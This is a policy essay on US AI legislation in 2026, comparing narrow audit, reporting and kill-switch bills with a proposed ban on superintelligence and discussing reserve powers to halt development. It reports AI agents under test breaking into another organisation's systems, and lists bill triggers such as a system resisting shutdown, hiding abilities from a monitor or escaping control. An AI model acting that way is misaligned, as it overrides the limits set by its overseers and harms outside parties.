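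By these tests, Trahan's November proposal is much better than the June draft. It would expand incident reporting, which keeps attention on the remaining danger, and let states go further. California's SB 53 also has a modest way to grow, because state officials must recommend updates to its main definitions every year. A voluntary testing programme run by a centre that Congress has never written into law looks much weaker, because companies can withdraw and the next administration can close the centre.

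Campaigners for a ban could ask for changes that would make an audit bill more useful to them. For example, the bill could set minimum standards that states may exceed, instead of preempting state laws. It could also require public reports and set a deadline for Congress to review the law.

The sponsors of narrow bills have a harder problem, because they want votes from colleagues who hope never to discuss AI regulation again. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, supported the FRONTIER Act without encouraging that hope. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Subramanyam called the bill an important step that could actually pass and added that "this is only the first step". In the same announcement, Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road". If the bill passes,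 companies will quote that promise to oppose any stronger bill.

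## Timing, incidents and laws that hold a halt in reserve

Campaigners cannot choose when legislators will listen to them. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, studied this problem in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that a workable proposal has its best chance if it is ready when officials recognise a problem and the political mood favours action. He called such a moment a policy window. A disaster or an election can open one, but it seldom stays open long. Officials may decide that they have dealt with the problem, or they may try, fail and move on.

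People often have a solution before they know which problem it will solve. In one of Kingdon's examples, supporters of public transport proposed it first as a solution to traffic jams, then to air pollution and later to fuel shortages. A ban on superintelligence could likewise appeal to legislators worried about cyberattacks one year and unemployment the next.

For a ban campaigner, poor odds today therefore matter less than having a draft text, sponsors and good answers to objections ready when the odds improve. But Kingdon also found that specialists discard many ideas as unworkable, too expensive or contrary to common values before a window opens. A ban is more vulnerable to all three objections than a reporting law. A reporting law can also use a small opening, such as space in a defence bill, while a ban probably needs a sympathetic president and a frightened Congress at the same time.

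Kingdon's account is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because you can always say that a failed bill lacked one of the three elements. The events of 2026 are still a useful test, because an alarming problem appeared suddenly and Congress soon had both kinds of bill before it.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had entered another organisation's systems without permission. Other developers later admitted to similar incidents.

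| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Obernolte and Trahan publish a long draft bill on AI |
| Late June | Nathaniel Moran introduces a bill on incident reporting |
| July | OpenAI discloses the intrusion |
| 23 July | Sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their ban |
| September | Ten House members ask their leaders to speed up pending AI bills |
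| 23–24 September | Sanders and Casar introduce the ban |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the voluntary White House accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers |
| Early December | Members publish two stronger safety bills |

The narrow bills came first because their sponsors had started work before anyone knew of the intrusion. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best*. Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced his reporting bill in June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). He and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, then sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, whose text is dated 13 July. They could therefore introduce it within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and the press treated it as a response, as in Politico's headline *House AI ‘kill switch’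 bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). On 6 August Lieu said that Congress had to pass the bill that year because AI models were already hacking companies, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

The ban reached Congress two months after the disclosure, when members were about to leave to campaign. A week earlier, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a very small bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would require a kill switch controlled by companies, not the government. Kennedy thought nothing larger could pass before the elections, or probably in the weeks after them.

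Lack of time was only part of the difficulty. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) describes how negotiators released a compromise on environmental permits on 30 September. The Senate passed an amended version by 63 votes to 32 on 19 November, and the House voted on final passage on 1 December. That bill was much more complicated than an incident-reporting rule, but committee leaders had negotiated it throughout the Congress and Trump strongly supported it. The AI bills lacked his support, although they addressed an alarming problem, their text was already written and the public mood was favourable. In an AP-NORC poll in September, reported by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast".

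Neither the ban nor the narrow bills won a vote, but audits made the most practical progress. The companies promised them in the accord, and in early December the White House gave developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The ban gained a text, sponsors and a place in the debate, a considerable advance for an idea that had no bill in the spring.

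The narrow bills also became much stronger. Hashim and colleagues count three serious ones in December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. A year earlier, California's legislators had removed even outside audits from SB 53.

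Nobody can tell how much the Sanders-Casar bill contributed to this. The stronger bills followed it and look moderate beside it, but they also followed the incidents, the company leaders' own calls to slow down and a Democratic landslide.

### Whether there is time for small steps

Some campaigners reject narrow bills because they expect superintelligence within a few years. In the earlier examples, narrow laws took from under two years to 40 years to grow into stronger ones. A single narrow law also takes a long time to work. If Congress passed the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 1 March 2027, officials would have 180 days, until late August, to write rules for licensing independent verifiers. The largest developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire a verifier, who would have six months to produce a report. Even if officials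 issued the first licence the day they finished the rules, the first compulsory report might not arrive until February 2029, after the next president had taken office.

The SAFE draft has the same weakness. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the speed of AI development.

The obvious reply is that a ban passed without preparation would fail too. Congress could ban superintelligence within a week if it were frightened enough, but officials would still need to know which training runs to stop, where the chips are and how to tell whether a foreign rival had also stopped. If they had never seen a developer's records, they would have to learn all this during the emergency.

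A pause could relieve some of this pressure. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. A bill that stopped training runs above 10^26 operations for a year would be short, and several draft bills already use that threshold. But Congress would still have to pass it quickly over Trump's objections, and it failed to do that with much weaker bills in 2026.

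Someone who expects superintelligence before 2029 might reasonably conclude that neither campaign in Congress is the best use of the next two years. The White House produced its accord about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, faster than Congress passed any law. A president who changed his mind could act even faster, so persuading the people around him might achieve more than campaigning for another bill.

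### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Governments might decide to halt AI development when they no longer can. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could put them in that position. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants an international halt. Under the system he has in mind, countries would forbid training runs above a set size, move most AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and inspect one another.

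| Kind of change | Examples | Whether governments could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over chips | Smugglers spread them, more countries learn to make them, or owners defeat the monitoring | Difficult, though they could fix the monitoring |
| Weaker training limits | Better algorithms need fewer chips, or developers train one model across many small sites | Almost impossible for algorithms, difficult for scattered training |
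| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, somebody releases it, or it spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Political obstacles | People depend on AI, companies gain influence, or rivals refuse inspections | Difficult for dependence, possible for the others |

The changes make one another worse. For instance, better algorithms let a small hidden cluster do more, so they matter more if many chips are missing from official records.

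Algorithms may be the hardest of these to control. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one in a little over eight years at the slower rate, or in about 27 months at the faster rate.

Barnett also argues that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model. The largest openly available models are about a terabyte in size, so a copy would fit on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett counts a model as dangerous even if it could only help to build a more dangerous successor. By his standard, a law that triggers a halt only after visible harm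 could therefore come too late.

He acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. But his argument is hard to use for choosing between campaigns, because a point of no return could be two years away or 20.

In the meantime, Barnett recommends measures that fall well short of a halt. Governments would trace existing chips and require new ones to report their location, and small users would rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. He also wants compulsory reports on capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and research into ways of telling training from ordinary use. He suggests audits and resident inspectors as further options. A MIRI researcher and a lobbyist for the FRONTIER Act could therefore agree on much of the next bill. But the FRONTIER Act leaves out chip tracking, which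 a later halt would depend on. Campaigners who accept Barnett's argument might do more good by adding chip tracking to a narrow bill than by strengthening its audits.

### Whether to rely on an accident

If incidents open policy windows, preventing them could mean fewer such windows. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, summarise an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that ordinary safety work reduces the small accidents that might frighten the public into supporting a ban. If only a ban can prevent extinction, the safety work may make extinction more likely. The philosophers suggest that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win a ban.

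Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for a ban that might never pass or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that the plan would work. A company could present a small accident as a fault it has since repaired, while a very large one might leave nobody able to impose a ban. The most dangerous systems might also behave well until they were too powerful to stop, so no useful accident would happen in time.

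The July intrusion suggests that campaigners can make use of incidents while still trying to prevent them. Although it apparently killed nobody, it gave sponsors a reason to introduce two bills within days because the public found out about it. Campaigners can also insist that companies disclose the accidents that do happen, much as airlines report near misses.

The current bills would keep much of the information about incidents from the public. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would report most serious incidents confidentially to an official within 72 hours. Congress and the president would receive yearly summaries, without company names, from January 2028. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt non-public reports from freedom of information laws. Secrecy may encourage companies to report frankly, and publishing some details would help attackers. But campaigners who want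 incident reports to build support for a ban should ask for a version that the public can read.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on job losses instead. They argue that rapid automation could lead unions in many countries to demand a ban on frontier research together, which would also protect people who had never worried about extinction. Unemployment is harder to dismiss as a technical fault, and unions already know how to organise large numbers of people.

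Their plan requires job losses to come quickly, because workers may blame themselves or accept small concessions if the losses are gradual. They therefore suggest that, for now, people who want a ban might support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it. This suggestion faces much the same moral objection as allowing accidents. They reply that society generally permits firms to replace workers with machines, provided the firms follow basic procedures such as giving notice. They also admit that mass unemployment could help authoritarian leaders, make more skilled people willing to misuse AI and raise the risk of war.

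The plan has a practical weakness that they also recognise. One group would have to speed up automation while another organised the workers harmed by it, and the plan could collapse if those workers found out. The proposal is now in a philosophy journal, so an industry lobbyist can show it to a union leader. Unions may also want something other than a ban, as the AFL-CIO's response to the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* suggested.

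A campaigner can work with unions without speeding anything up. Sanders already does this by campaigning on both jobs and extinction. Job losses might still come too late, since companies can build dangerous systems before most employers have learned to use the current ones.

### Powers to halt AI later

A reserve power lets legislators prepare for a halt without deciding now that one is needed. The two House bills of July 2026 contain quite different versions of this power. Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, does not mention AI but is broad enough to cover an AI emergency.

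| Law or bill | Trigger | Who decides | What they can stop | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Development, release or internal use | 45 days at first, then renewable 90-day orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has already happened | Homeland Security Secretary | Access to a model, or the running model itself | None stated |
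| Civil Contingencies Act | An emergency has begun or is about to | Ministers, with Parliament's approval within seven days | Almost any activity, if stopping it is necessary and proportionate | 30 days, renewable |

The FRONTIER Act's power reaches further into a company, because the Commerce Secretary could stop a model during training, before anyone outside the company had used it. An order would also normally cover models the developer made by modifying the original. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a catastrophic risk under the Act is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do this by helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping control.

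An independent verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill makes very little provision for the under secretary's office, so the Secretary might have few experts to ask. If the Secretary issued an order, the company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. The company could then go to court. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

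The Secretary would find it hard to turn such an order into a long pause, because a two-year halt would take about eight consecutive final orders after the provisional one, each with a new finding of imminent danger. The July bill also makes this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so a president who wanted to use an older emergency law would have to give a different reason. Campaigners who support the bill should ask its sponsors to remove that provision.

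The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make large AI companies keep the technical means to shut their systems down. Before officials could order a shutdown, the Homeland Security Secretary would have to determine that a covered incident "has occurred". Such an incident might be a system resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, escaping control, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as letting officials order a shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

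The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that prompted so much of the debate were being tested when they entered outside systems. Officials could argue that an intrusion into a real company is no longer part of a test, but the developer's lawyers would argue the opposite. A sponsor could settle this by adding a sentence that extends the bill to any test affecting outsiders.

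The actions listed in the Kill Switch Act apply to models that are already running, and none of these actions stops training. The bill also determines which companies it covers by their revenue from technology they offer to others, so it may not reach a model that a developer uses only in-house. According to Barnett, these in-house models are the ones to stop first. The FRONTIER Act is therefore more useful for preventing superintelligence, while the Kill Switch Act is better suited to a product that has begun to do harm.

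### Whether officials would use the power

Carlsmith calls preparing for a halt "building the brakes". He thinks there is a strong case for gaining the ability to restrain AI even while people disagree about whether to use it, because governments may get better evidence later. He argues that anyone who admits survival might depend on slowing down, but opposes every means of doing so, is in effect planning to die if survival does depend on it.

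He has more hope for domestic regulation than for international agreements, but not much for either. Governments exist partly to solve problems that competing companies cannot solve alone, and he would make it illegal to proceed with dangerous development until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. He also expects that political support could grow quickly once AI starts to transform daily life. If that opened what Kingdon calls a policy window, a reserve power would let officials act without a new law.

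The main worry about a power to halt AI development held in reserve is that no official would dare to use it. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration could have grounded the aircraft, and its own analysis suggested that about 15 more might crash over the fleet's lifetime without a repair, but it let them fly while Boeing worked on the software. A second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157, and the agency grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so. British ministers also left the Civil Contingencies Act unused during the Covid-19 pandemic and asked Parliament for a new law instead.

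A Commerce Secretary would find it harder to act against an AI company. He would probably have to act before anyone had died, on evidence that the company disputed, and the president who appointed him could dismiss him for it. If hospitals and banks relied on the company's model, a shutdown would do immediate and obvious damage, and people would still disagree about whether it had prevented a disaster.

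Yet officials can get results from a power they seldom use. In 2011 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to order food recalls, and the agency first used it in 2018. Companies usually recall unsafe food themselves when the agency asks, partly because they know it can force them. An AI developer might likewise delay a model after a private call from the Commerce Department. This works only if the company thinks the Secretary might act, and Trump's public statements currently give it little reason to think so.

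Legislators can make a reserve power easier to use. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict one use of a model or one group of users, which would take less courage on the Secretary's part than stopping a whole company. The Kill Switch Act encourages measures such as slowing a system down or returning to an earlier version. A bill could also require the Secretary to answer a verifier's warning in writing within a few days and send the answer to Congress, so that the Secretary would run some political risk by doing nothing.

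A licensing law avoids more of the problem because the model stays off the market until officials approve it. A nervous or understaffed regulator would delay a release under the MONITOR Act but let it go ahead under an emergency power. A ban shares this advantage, since most companies obey a clear prohibition without waiting for an official to contact them, whereas a reserve power forbids nothing until somebody signs an order. A president who opposed the ban could still tell prosecutors to ignore violations, but a company that relied on this would risk prosecution under the next president.
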